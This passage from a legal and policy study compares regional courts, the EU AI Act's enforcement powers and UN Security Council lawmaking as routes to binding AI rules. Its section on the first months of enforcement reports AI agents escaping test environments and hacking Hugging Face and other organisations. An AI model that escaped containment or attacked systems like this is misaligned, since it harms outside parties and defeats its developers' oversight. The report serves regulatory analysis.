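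Helfer and colleagues give three reasons why the tribunal's success did not spread to other subjects. Andean rules outside intellectual property are often vague or full of exceptions, because governments that send only about a tenth of their trade to one another have little reason to bind themselves. The tribunal also read those rules narrowly, which gave companies less reason to sue. And other subjects had no counterpart to the intellectual property agencies and their specialist lawyers, whose careers depended on people following the rules. They consider the last reason perhaps the most important, but concede that any explanation of why nobody brought cases is tentative. The reasons also reinforce one another, since vague rules attract few lawsuits and a court with few lawsuits has little chance to clarify the rules. In their later book, *Transplanting International Courts*, Alter and Helfer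 also conclude that the tribunal is effective, but only in intellectual property.

The Andean tribunal changed what national agencies did, even though its member countries had neither strong national courts nor a thriving common market. This is evidence that a court of this kind does not need either. The tribunal did need a domestic body that made thousands of routine decisions under regional law and wanted those decisions to stand.

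### Three African courts that governments attacked

Alter, Gathii and Helfer (2016), in *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa*, compare three courts. All belong to regional economic communities that decide by consensus and include both fragile democracies and authoritarian governments. In all three, individuals could sue a member state without going through a national judge. Most of the cases have concerned human rights and good government, and fewer have concerned trade.

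The tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) fared worst. In 2005, Zimbabwe amended its constitution to let the state take farmland and bar the owners from challenging the seizures in court. Mike Campbell, a white farmer, brought a case to the tribunal, and dozens of others joined it. In November 2008, in *Campbell v Zimbabwe*, the tribunal held that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to justice and discriminated against them by race, and that it owed compensation to those who had lost their land. Zimbabwe refused to comply and argued that the tribunal had no lawful basis. A review that SADC commissioned rejected that argument, but the heads of state had already suspended the tribunal in 2010, and they left it without working judges. In 2014 they adopted a protocol for a new tribunal that would hear only disputes between states.

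Zimbabwe's High Court refused to enforce the ruling, but South Africa's Constitutional Court let the farmers have a Zimbabwean government property in Cape Town sold to recover their legal costs. In 2018 the same court held that South Africa's president had acted unlawfully in supporting the tribunal's downgrading. Neither South African decision brought the tribunal back, because an independent court in one member state could not make the other governments restore it.

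Kenya reacted even faster to a ruling by the East African Court of Justice. The treaty of the East African Community (EAC) requires each member state's parliament to elect the country's members of the regional assembly. Kenya had instead divided its seats among the parties according to their strength in parliament. Opposition politicians sued, and on 27 November 2006 the court ordered the community not to recognise Kenya's nominees until the case was decided.

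According to Alter and colleagues, Kenya first tried behind the scenes to have the court abolished, but Tanzania and Uganda would not agree. It then tried to force the two Kenyan judges off the case by raising old corruption allegations against them, and later apologised to one of them. Its third attempt partly succeeded. Within three weeks of the court's order, the three member states had approved treaty changes that created an appeals division, added grounds for removing judges and gave private parties only two months to bring a complaint.

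The court confirmed in March 2007 that Kenya had broken the treaty. In 2008 it found that the amendments were also procedurally defective, because the governments had not let civil society take part, but it left them in force. Kenya made the court more cautious and harder to use, but the court still hears cases that amount to human rights claims, although the treaty defers its jurisdiction over human rights to a later date.

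The Gambian government failed to weaken the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). In June 2008 the court found that the Gambia had unlawfully detained and mistreated a journalist, Ebrima Manneh, and ordered it to release him and pay him $100,000. While a second journalist's torture case was pending, the Gambia proposed six changes to the court's powers. One would have required victims to try their national courts first, and another would have limited human rights cases to treaties that the accused state had ratified. The second change mattered because the Gambia had not ratified the UN convention against torture.

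Rules like these are common in other human rights systems, so the proposals could have seemed like ordinary reform. But eleven non-governmental organisations publicly denounced them as an attempt to escape the torture case. Lawyers filed an emergency suit, and officials at the ECOWAS Commission made sure that rights groups knew about the meeting that would consider the changes. Government legal experts recommended against the proposals in autumn 2009, and the justice ministers agreed. The critics had protected the court, but The Gambia went on ignoring both journalists' judgments for years.

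Many theories of international courts predict that judges will avoid rulings that provoke governments. Alter and colleagues think these judges took the risk because they expected lawyers' associations and community officials to defend them. Alter and colleagues also argue that differences in state power, court design or the subject of the cases cannot fully explain the three outcomes. In their view, the consensus rule normally protects a court, so a government that wants to weaken one has to bypass the usual procedure, and the court's supporters can stop this if they have time to organise. Supporters had time in West Africa but much less in East Africa, where the presidents approved the amendments on the sidelines of an unrelated meeting.

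That explanation fits the Gambian and Kenyan cases well. It is less complete for SADC, because *Campbell* challenged a central policy of a government whose neighbours had also fought colonial rule and disliked siding with white landowners. The nature of the violations, one of the factors in Helfer and Slaughter's checklist, would predict trouble in such a case however well the court's supporters organised.

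### Which conditions the courts had

The table compares the four courts on private access, independent national judges, trade between members, and domestic agencies with a stake in the rules. The Andean study highlights the last two conditions.

| Court | Private access | Independent national judges | Trade between members | Domestic agencies with a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andean | Through national courts; also by complaint to the secretariat since the 1990s reforms | Weak overall, but Colombia's top administrative court cooperated | About a tenth of their total trade | Strong in intellectual property, absent elsewhere |
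| SADC | Direct until the suspension; removed in the 2014 protocol | Strong in South Africa, weak in Zimbabwe | A minority of their trade | None in the land dispute |
| East African | Direct, with a two-month limit added after the Kenyan case | Little tradition of independence | A minority of their trade | None in the election dispute |
| ECOWAS | Direct in human rights cases, without trying national courts first | Weak in many members | A minority of their trade | None; rights groups and Commission officials defended the court |

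The main difference between the courts that succeeded and those that failed is whether an organised group had a continuing interest in their rulings. The type of group also mattered, since the Andean agencies could carry out a judgment themselves, whereas the West African campaigners could only embarrass a government that refused to comply. Access alone cannot explain why one African court survived intact and another lost its powers, because all three accepted direct complaints from individuals at the time governments attacked them. Nor can trade between members, which was limited everywhere.

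Even a well-defended court loses its authority over a state that leaves. Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso, all under military governments, announced in January 2024 that they were quitting ECOWAS, which had imposed sanctions after their coups. They left on 29 January 2025, after the one-year notice period required by the treaty. In December 2023 the ECOWAS Court had ordered Niger to free its deposed president, Mohamed Bazoum, but the junta kept him in detention. The court had also ruled against Niger in 2008 for tolerating slavery, in one of its most widely praised judgments. People in Niger can no longer bring cases to the court over what their government does now.

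The three governments blamed sanctions and foreign influence for their decision, so it would be wrong to treat the court as the main cause. But they had less to lose by leaving than an EU member would. They kept the West African CFA franc, which a separate union manages, and had already formed an alliance with one another. A community's court can impose less on states that gain less from membership.

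### What regional bodies outside Europe can do about AI

None of the African communities has yet given its court a binding AI safety law to apply. The continent-wide African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy encourages governments to adopt national strategies, build up data and computing capacity, and manage risks, but it creates no legal duties. The Union has a binding treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, the Malabo Convention of 2014, which gives people some protection against decisions made solely by automated processing. The convention took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force. Like treaties in general, it binds only the states that specifically consented to it, in this case by ratifying it.

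ECOWAS went further on data protection in 2010 with a supplementary act, a type of act that binds all its members. It restricts courts' use of automated processing as a basis for decisions about a person's behaviour, but does not cover the testing of powerful models. The EAC's assembly can pass laws that take precedence over similar national ones, although any member's head of state can block a bill by withholding assent. Neither organisation is known to have adopted a binding instrument specifically on AI.

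The ECOWAS Court could still hear a case about a government's use of AI, since it can apply existing human rights treaties. It ruled in 2020 that Togo had violated freedom of expression by shutting down the internet during protests, and in 2022 that Nigeria had done so by suspending Twitter. Ruling against a state that used AI for unlawful surveillance would be a fairly small extension of those decisions. But the court could not hear a claim against an AI developer, because it decided in a 2010 case about oil pollution in the Niger Delta that it had no jurisdiction over companies.

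The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and an expanded guide on generative AI a year later. Both are voluntary. In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said that his country would propose a regional legal framework for AI when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. But ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus and has no court like the ones described here. Making the guide binding, as some proposed in 2026, would therefore require the agreement of all eleven members, and each government would probably have to ratify the result. ASEAN is using this process for its planned digital economy agreement, which is meant to be legally binding.

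The Andean case suggests that if a regional body's members did agree on binding AI rules, it might start with products that companies release in large numbers, such as AI systems for hiring or lending. National agencies that registered these systems, charged fees for doing so and applied a common regional text would have the same reasons to defend that text as the trademark offices had. Frontier AI models are a harder fit because only a few companies release them, and a decision to block one would be politically charged from the start. The Andean Tribunal built its authority on well over a thousand mostly low-stakes disputes. A regional court whose first important AI case was about blocking a frontier model would be closer to the position of the SADC tribunal in *Campbell* than to that of the Andean Tribunal in a trademark appeal.

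## The EU AI Act and the powers delegated to the European Commission

Unlike the African communities and ASEAN, the EU has its own binding AI law, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (AI Act), adopted in 2024. It includes rules for frontier AI models that no single member state could have vetoed. The Act is a regulation under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU (TFEU), so it binds companies directly, including American and Chinese developers that sell models in Europe.

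### A voting rule that states accepted for other reasons

The Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to make its internal market work better. The justification was that 27 different AI laws would divide that market. The Commission proposes laws under Article 114, which must then be approved by both the European Parliament and the Council, where each member state is represented by a minister.

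Harmonising national laws once required every government's vote. The member states gave up that veto in the Single European Act, a treaty that took effect in 1987 after all twelve had ratified it. They wanted to complete the common market by 1992 and expected vetoes to delay it. Countries that joined later accepted the loss of the veto as part of membership. So the AI Act depends on general consent that governments gave to a trade project more than thirty years before the Commission proposed a law on AI.

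The Council now passes a law by qualified majority if at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. States with more than 35 per cent of the population can therefore block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. If only three object, the law passes even if the others contain less than 65 per cent of the population.

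### France, Germany and Italy in November 2023

In the last weeks of negotiation over the AI Act, Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models, then the usual term for large models that companies can adapt to many tasks. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper opposing such duties and proposing that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. France had a promising developer to protect, Mistral AI, and Germany had Aleph Alpha.

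Germany, France and Italy had about 19, 15 and 13 per cent of the EU's population, or 47 per cent together. The other 24 states had about 53 per cent, well short of the 65 per cent needed to pass the law. But blocking it also required at least four states, so the law would still have passed if the other 24 had voted for it. Any fourth state would have been enough to block it, even Malta, with about 0.1 per cent of the population.

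The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. The duties stayed binding, but the heavier ones applied only to the most capable models, and developers could use a code of practice to show that they complied. Germany and then France dropped their remaining reservations, and the ambassadors of all 27 states endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 21 May.

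The three main objectors ended up supporting the AI Act, so it is not a clear example of a state being bound against its will. The voting rule probably still affected the result, because if the Council had needed unanimity, any one of the three could have insisted on removing the rules on AI models. But they also had other reasons to settle, since they wanted the rest of the Act and European elections were due in June.

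### Changing the compute threshold without a new law

A government's position is much weaker once the law exists and the Commission wants to adjust it. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Article 51 lets the Commission change that number by delegated act, a binding rule that it makes under a power granted in a law. Article 97 and the EU treaties set the procedure:

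1. The Commission consults experts appointed by the member states. They give advice but have no vote.
2. It adopts the new threshold and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Each of them has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720. Absences and abstentions help the Commission.
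5. The Council can object only by a reinforced qualified majority of 20 states with at least 65 per cent of the population. The higher figure applies because the Council is not voting on a Commission proposal.
6. If neither objects in time, the new threshold takes effect. If either does, the Commission must drop it or start again.

In the Council, an ordinary law needs the support of at least 15 member states, while blocking a delegated act requires at least 20 to object, so an objection fails if eight governments do nothing. If France, Germany and Italy disliked a new threshold, they would need 17 other governments to join them to block it there.

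Delegated acts are hard for member states to block. In 2022 the Commission used one to classify some gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments, despite protests from several governments. In Parliament, 278 members voted to object, short of the 353 then required. The Council raised no objection, and the act took effect in January 2023. Austria sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed its case in September 2025.

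The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173* bases this power on Article 290 TFEU, which allows the Commission to amend or supplement only the non-essential parts of a law. The Commission can therefore move the threshold, but it could not forbid companies to train any model above it, because that would be a new policy and would need a new law.

The delegation also has a fixed term. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI*, it runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and covers the threshold, the criteria for designating other models and the documents that developers must keep. activeMind.legal's *Article 97* adds that it renews automatically for equal periods unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end of each period. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

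### Implementing acts and the code of practice

The Commission also makes implementing acts, which set out how to apply a law uniformly and may not change or add to it. Governments have a more direct say in these acts because a committee of national representatives votes on each draft. A qualified majority against a draft normally blocks it, although the Commission can turn to an appeal committee. Without a qualified majority for or against, the Commission can usually go ahead. One exception covers measures to protect human health or safety, so a government could argue that some AI rules need a qualified majority in favour.

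On 20 July 2026 the Commission used this procedure to adopt Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out how it evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the measures follow the committee's opinion. The regulation took effect on 10 August. According to the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and every level of access that the developer's own staff have during an evaluation. It can also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

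In emergencies, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case, based on prima facie evidence, in particular to keep a model off the market. This could be its most useful power over frontier AI models, since a ban after release may come too late. But the power may be vulnerable in court. Articles 91 to 93 of the 2024 Act do not mention interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission has used an implementing act to give itself a new power.

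The code of practice is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. The 2024 text let the Commission write common rules itself if the experts failed to produce an adequate code. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes to replace binding duties, but the Act kept the duties and made the code a way to meet them.

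### What the Commission can demand of a developer

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

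Article 88 reserves enforcement of these duties to the Commission. Its AI Office, a department of the Commission itself, does the work. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers:

- Article 91: to require documents and information.
- Article 92: to evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, when the information is insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk.
- Article 93: to require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model in Europe, withdraw it or recall it.
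- Article 101: to fine a provider that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a demand under Article 93.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion. A start-up that earns almost nothing could still face a fine of €15 million.

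No government votes on any of these steps. They count as decisions by an independent organ on the scale of how much say an objecting state has. A company can challenge these decisions before the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The powers do not yet cover every model equally. According to EUbusiness, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. The European Commission also calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

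### The first four months of enforcement

The first real test of the Commission's powers came before they took effect. In July 2026 agents running on two OpenAI models left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Commission officials said both companies had briefed them before going public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

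The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

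Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies may ignore a "simple" request under other parts of the Act, but Article 101 allows providers of general-purpose models to be fined for failing to answer a request under Article 91, as well as for answering it misleadingly.

At first the Commission did not name the recipients. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that on 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. She said that the Commission had also sent binding requests to several Chinese companies. No Chinese or American official had to agree to these requests, but requesting documents from a company is much easier than making it change a model.

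The incidents have exposed a gap in the AI Act, which does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act therefore cannot cover a model that is still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they do once a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

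The Commission's second argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems stronger than the one about escape because it relies on a duty stated in the Act. The EU courts would still have to reconcile Article 55 with the research exemption, and a narrow reading of the article would exclude much of what happens inside a laboratory before release.

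In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

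By then the Commission had announced no fine, no recall and no formal proceedings under these powers. Four months is too short to conclude that enforcement is weak. The Commission issued its first fines under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the market power of large online platforms, about thirteen months after the main duties took effect. But AI developers can release several new models in thirteen months. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the signatories ask EU leaders to support enforcement measures up to fines and removal from the market. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

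Pressure from Washington may slow the Commission further. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". The Commission decides whether to fine OpenAI, but it also negotiates trade for all 27 member states, so it would have to deal with any American tariffs that followed.

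### Why the EU cannot simply hand the job to an independent agency

An agency with no role in trade policy would be less exposed to such threats, but EU law restricts what such an agency may decide, under a doctrine that began with a case from the 1950s. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the amount it had to pay. In 1958 the European Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to strict review, but not a wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy.

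The Court relaxed the doctrine in 2014. Legislators had given the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, the power to ban short selling (bets that a share price will fall) when it threatened financial stability. The United Kingdom, then a member, asked the Court to annul that power. It argued among other things that the agency had too much discretion and that Article 114 could not support decisions aimed at particular firms. The Court's Advocate General agreed with the second point and thought the proper basis was Article 352, which requires unanimity and would have let any state veto such a power. The judges instead upheld the power because the law set out precise conditions for using it and courts could review each decision.

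By analogy, the EU could probably create an AI agency by qualified majority and let it block a model that fails a defined test. Letting that agency decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable would be much harder. This is a serious restriction for frontier AI models, because experts still disagree about which tests matter. The Commission can exercise more discretion, which is a good reason to keep enforcement there, despite any political drawbacks.

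A law based on Article 114 must genuinely help the internal market, so the article does not give the EU a general power to regulate. After being outvoted on a directive banning tobacco advertising, Germany challenged it on this ground, and the Court annulled it in 2000. The AI Act is much easier to defend, since developers sell the same models across Europe. A ban on training a dangerous model that nobody intended to sell would have a weaker connection to the market.

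### National security and the power to repeal

The Act does not apply to AI systems, however dangerous, that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the legislators had little choice but to exclude these systems. The Act still covers a general-purpose model that the public can buy, even if an army also buys it.

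Member states can also weaken the Act by majority, provided the Commission proposes the change and Parliament approves it. All three acted quickly on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 after companies complained that technical standards were not ready. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates from 8 July 2026 and rests on Article 114, like most of the original Act. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, were due to apply. It postponed those rules by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

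The package also tightened some rules. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. It also extended the AI Office's remit to more of the systems that developers build on their own models. Most importantly for frontier AI, it kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcement against general-purpose models.

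A rule made by qualified majority is therefore less secure than one in a treaty that every party must agree to amend. The European Court of Justice's early rulings survived partly because any government satisfied with them could block a treaty change, whereas even three governments together cannot block changes to the AI Act.

### Whether the Act sets rules for the rest of the world

Supporters of the Act often claim that it will shape AI well beyond Europe. A company that must meet strict rules in a large market may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere, and other governments may then copy the rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this mechanism the Brussels effect. Sekine, in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, thinks the Act might spread in this way and expects global AI governance to stay fragmented if it does not.

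The effect depends on whether a company can treat Europe separately. Suppose a developer earns 20 from its European sales before the cost of complying with a new rule. Complying costs 5 in Europe, and applying the same rule in the rest of the world would cost another 8 in delays and lost customers. Maintaining a separate European version would cost 3.

| The developer's choice | What it earns from the decision |
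|---|---|
| One version worldwide that meets the EU rule | 20 − 5 − 8 = 7 |
| A separate version for Europe | 20 − 5 − 3 = 12 |
| No release in Europe | 0 |

With these numbers, the developer makes a separate version and follows the rule only in Europe. It would follow the rule elsewhere only if the separate version cost more than 8. If meeting the rule in Europe alone cost more than 17, the developer would leave the European market.

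The safety duties for the most capable models are the part of the Act most likely to influence what developers do outside the EU. A company can cheaply add a label or a content filter for European users only, or release a product there a few months later. If a duty affects training, however, a separate European version would mean training a second frontier model. Better security for a model's weights also protects them wherever the company sells access to the model. Even so, a safety test could delay only the European release while the same model goes on sale in the United States.

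Leading AI developers have often delayed or withheld products in the EU when European law made them uneasy. Google released its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, nearly four months after the United States and Britain. OpenAI brought its video generator Sora to the EU in February 2025, more than two months after its American launch. Meta went further in 2024, when the licence for its Llama 3.2 models barred companies and individuals based in the EU from using the versions that process images. These decisions mostly reflect uncertainty about data protection and other EU rules, so they are weak evidence of the burden the AI Act in particular imposes.

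Most of the large American developers signed the code of practice, and its safety commitments may affect their conduct outside the EU, because they concern how a company manages risk as a whole, which is hard to do for one region only. Other governments have followed the EU more selectively. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A few countries outside the EU are expected to adopt the Act itself. Candidate countries would do so as a condition of joining, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein would do so through the European Economic Area, the agreement that gives them access to the EU's internal market.

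The Commission acts as though the Act is not enough. According to Uuk's summary of a November 2026 *Financial Times* report, the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact, with Virkkunen pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The Act gives the Commission power over American and Chinese developers for as long as they want European customers. A developer that trained its most capable model outside Europe and used it only for its own research would probably have no obligations to the Commission under the Act, unless the model escaped and affected the EU market.

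## The UN Security Council as a lawmaker for all states

The 15 members of the Security Council, the UN body responsible for international peace, can impose a legal duty on all 193 UN members, and the other 178 have no vote. Unlike the EU's power over foreign AI developers, this power does not depend on access to a market. Since 2001 the Council has used it several times to make every state pass new laws. But five of its members, including the United States and China, can each veto such a decision.

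### How a Council decision binds every member

The power rests on the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, and works in four steps:

1. Under Article 39, the Council determines that something threatens or breaches international peace. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has interpreted the phrase broadly. In 2014 it applied it to the Ebola outbreak in Africa, although it ordered no compulsory measures.
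2. Under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that opens with Article 39, the Council decides what states must do. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as trade sanctions, and Article 42 covers military action.
3. Article 25 obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions.
4. Article 103 gives duties under the Charter priority over duties under any other treaty.

A decision needs nine votes. Any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto it by voting against it, but an abstention is not a veto. The other ten members serve two-year terms and have no veto.

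Libya tested Article 103 in 1992. The United States and Britain wanted Libya to hand over two men they accused of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya told the International Court of Justice that an aviation treaty, the Montreal Convention, let it prosecute the men itself. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council voted ten to none, with five abstentions, including China's, to order Libya to comply. The judges declined to protect Libya because, on a preliminary view, the Council's order took priority over the convention. Libya held out under sanctions until 1999, when it surrendered the men for trial by Scottish judges in the Netherlands.

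Every state that joins the UN consents in advance to Security Council decisions it cannot foresee, on a subject that the Council largely defines. On paper, that consent is already broad enough to cover AI safety rules, and the United States and China have both given it. But as permanent members, they can also veto new duties, so the Council cannot impose one on either of them unless that member votes for it or lets it pass.

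### Resolutions 1373 and 1540

For more than fifty years the Council mostly used Chapter VII against particular governments and armed groups. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which applied to every state and had no end date. States had to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny terrorists safe haven and bring them to justice.

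Much of the resolution's wording on financing came from a 1999 treaty against terrorist financing, which only four states had ratified and which was not yet in force. The Council's vote made the borrowed rules binding on all states, at least on paper. But the Council left out the treaty's description of a terrorist act, so each government could decide for itself whom its new laws covered, and some used them against political opponents.

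A Counter-Terrorism Committee of all 15 Council members monitors the resolution. States had 90 days to report what they had done, and by 2003 all 191 countries then in the UN had sent at least one report. Since 2004 the committee has had a staff of experts, who visit countries that agree to receive them. Universal reporting is impressive for an international body, but the reports give much more information about the laws a state has passed than about how its police and banks apply them.

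Resolution 1540 dates from 28 April 2004, a few months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. It concerns non-state actors, meaning people and organisations that do not act under a state's lawful authority. In the text that the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces, the Council finds that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens peace and, acting under Chapter VII, gives all states three main duties:

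- They must not support non-state actors that try to obtain such weapons.
- They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use the weapons, or to attempt, assist or finance any of this.
- They must control related materials, by accounting for them, physically protecting them, policing borders and regulating exports.

Another paragraph of the resolution provides that it does not alter states' rights under the main weapons treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the five permanent members as nuclear powers, so the resolution did not threaten their arsenals. The five were asking other states to adopt controls that they themselves mostly had already.

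States had six months to send a first report to a new committee of Council members. The Council created the committee for two years and has kept renewing it, most recently until November 2032. The committee counted 65 states with laws against the spread of all three kinds of weapon in 2006 and 140 in 2011. By 2016, more than a decade after the deadline, 17 of the UN's 193 members still had not reported.

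This is considerable progress for a rule that most states had no part in making. But the figures mainly record laws passed, not laws enforced, and the committee itself says that its experts' tables of each state's measures do not assess compliance. The Council has not imposed sanctions on any state merely for failing to pass the laws. Many poorer countries lack the staff to run an export control system, which explains some of the gaps better than defiance does. The resolution invites richer states to help them.

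The Council has continued to legislate since then. In 2014 it required states to criminalise travel abroad to join terrorist groups, and in 2017 it required them to build systems for collecting airline passenger data. The 2017 requirement is an encouraging precedent for AI because it shows that the Council can demand technical systems as well as new criminal offences.

### Whether the Council may legislate at all

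At an open meeting on 22 April 2004, six days before the vote on Resolution 1540, several governments objected to the Council's new role. Indonesia said that the Charter did not allow it to make laws for the world. India warned that the Council was taking on ever wider legislative powers at the expense of the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. Switzerland preferred treaties that all states could help write, and accepted legislation by the Council only in exceptional and urgent cases.

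These objections rest on the legal argument that Chapter VII gives the Council something like police powers. On this view, the Council can respond to a particular crisis with measures that end when the crisis does, but permanent rules about a general problem require a treaty, which states can refuse to join. Matthew Happold, a legal scholar, argued along these lines in 2003 that Resolution 1373 exceeded the Council's powers.

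Two articles from 2005 defend the practice. In *The Security Council as World Legislature*, Stefan Talmon argues that the Charter does not confine the Council to particular crises, because the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples and a general danger can threaten peace as much as a single government can. But he thinks the rules must be proportionate to the threat and should reflect what UN members generally want, because the Council acts on their behalf. In *The Security Council as Global Legislator*, Eric Rosand, an American lawyer and diplomat, stresses that the Council can act quickly, while a treaty can take years to negotiate and still leave out the states that matter most. He too thinks the Council should use the power sparingly and consult widely.

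The defenders have the stronger legal argument, partly because most states went on to report under both resolutions, which suggests they did not consider them void. The political objection is harder to answer. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, said that a body where five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes was poorly suited to overseeing the spread of weapons, though it voted for Resolution 1540 after revisions. A resolution on AI would face the same objection, because the countries with the most advanced AI industries would be writing rules for countries with almost no AI industry.

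### The Kadi judgment and the limits set by courts

In October 2001 the Council committee overseeing sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Taliban added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people whose assets all states had to freeze. The EU carried out the order through a regulation. Nobody showed Kadi the evidence, and he could not appeal to any court or tribunal at the UN, so he sued the EU. In 2005 a lower EU court held that it could not review a regulation that merely applied a Council decision, unless the decision breached *jus cogens*, the rules of international law that no state may set aside.

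The European Court of Justice disagreed on 3 September 2008. It said it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the Security Council's resolution, and that no international agreement, even the Charter, could override fundamental rights within the EU's legal order. The regulation had restricted Kadi's property without giving him a hearing or judicial protection. The Court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but kept it in effect for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

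The Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept him on the list. He won again before the lower court in 2010, the Security Council's committee removed his name in 2012, and the European Court of Justice rejected the final appeals in 2013. In 2009, the Security Council had created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. As with the German *Solange* rulings, a court refused to defer, and the higher authority improved its protection of rights in response.

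The Kadi judgment left states bound under international law, so an EU government that released Kadi's money would still have breached its duties under the UN Charter. The Charter, however, provided no way to make the EU court in Luxembourg defer to it. If the Council ordered states to cut off a named AI company from chips or money, the company could bring a similar case in Europe. A resolution that required states to pass general laws, like Resolution 1540, would be less open to such a challenge because it would not name anyone.

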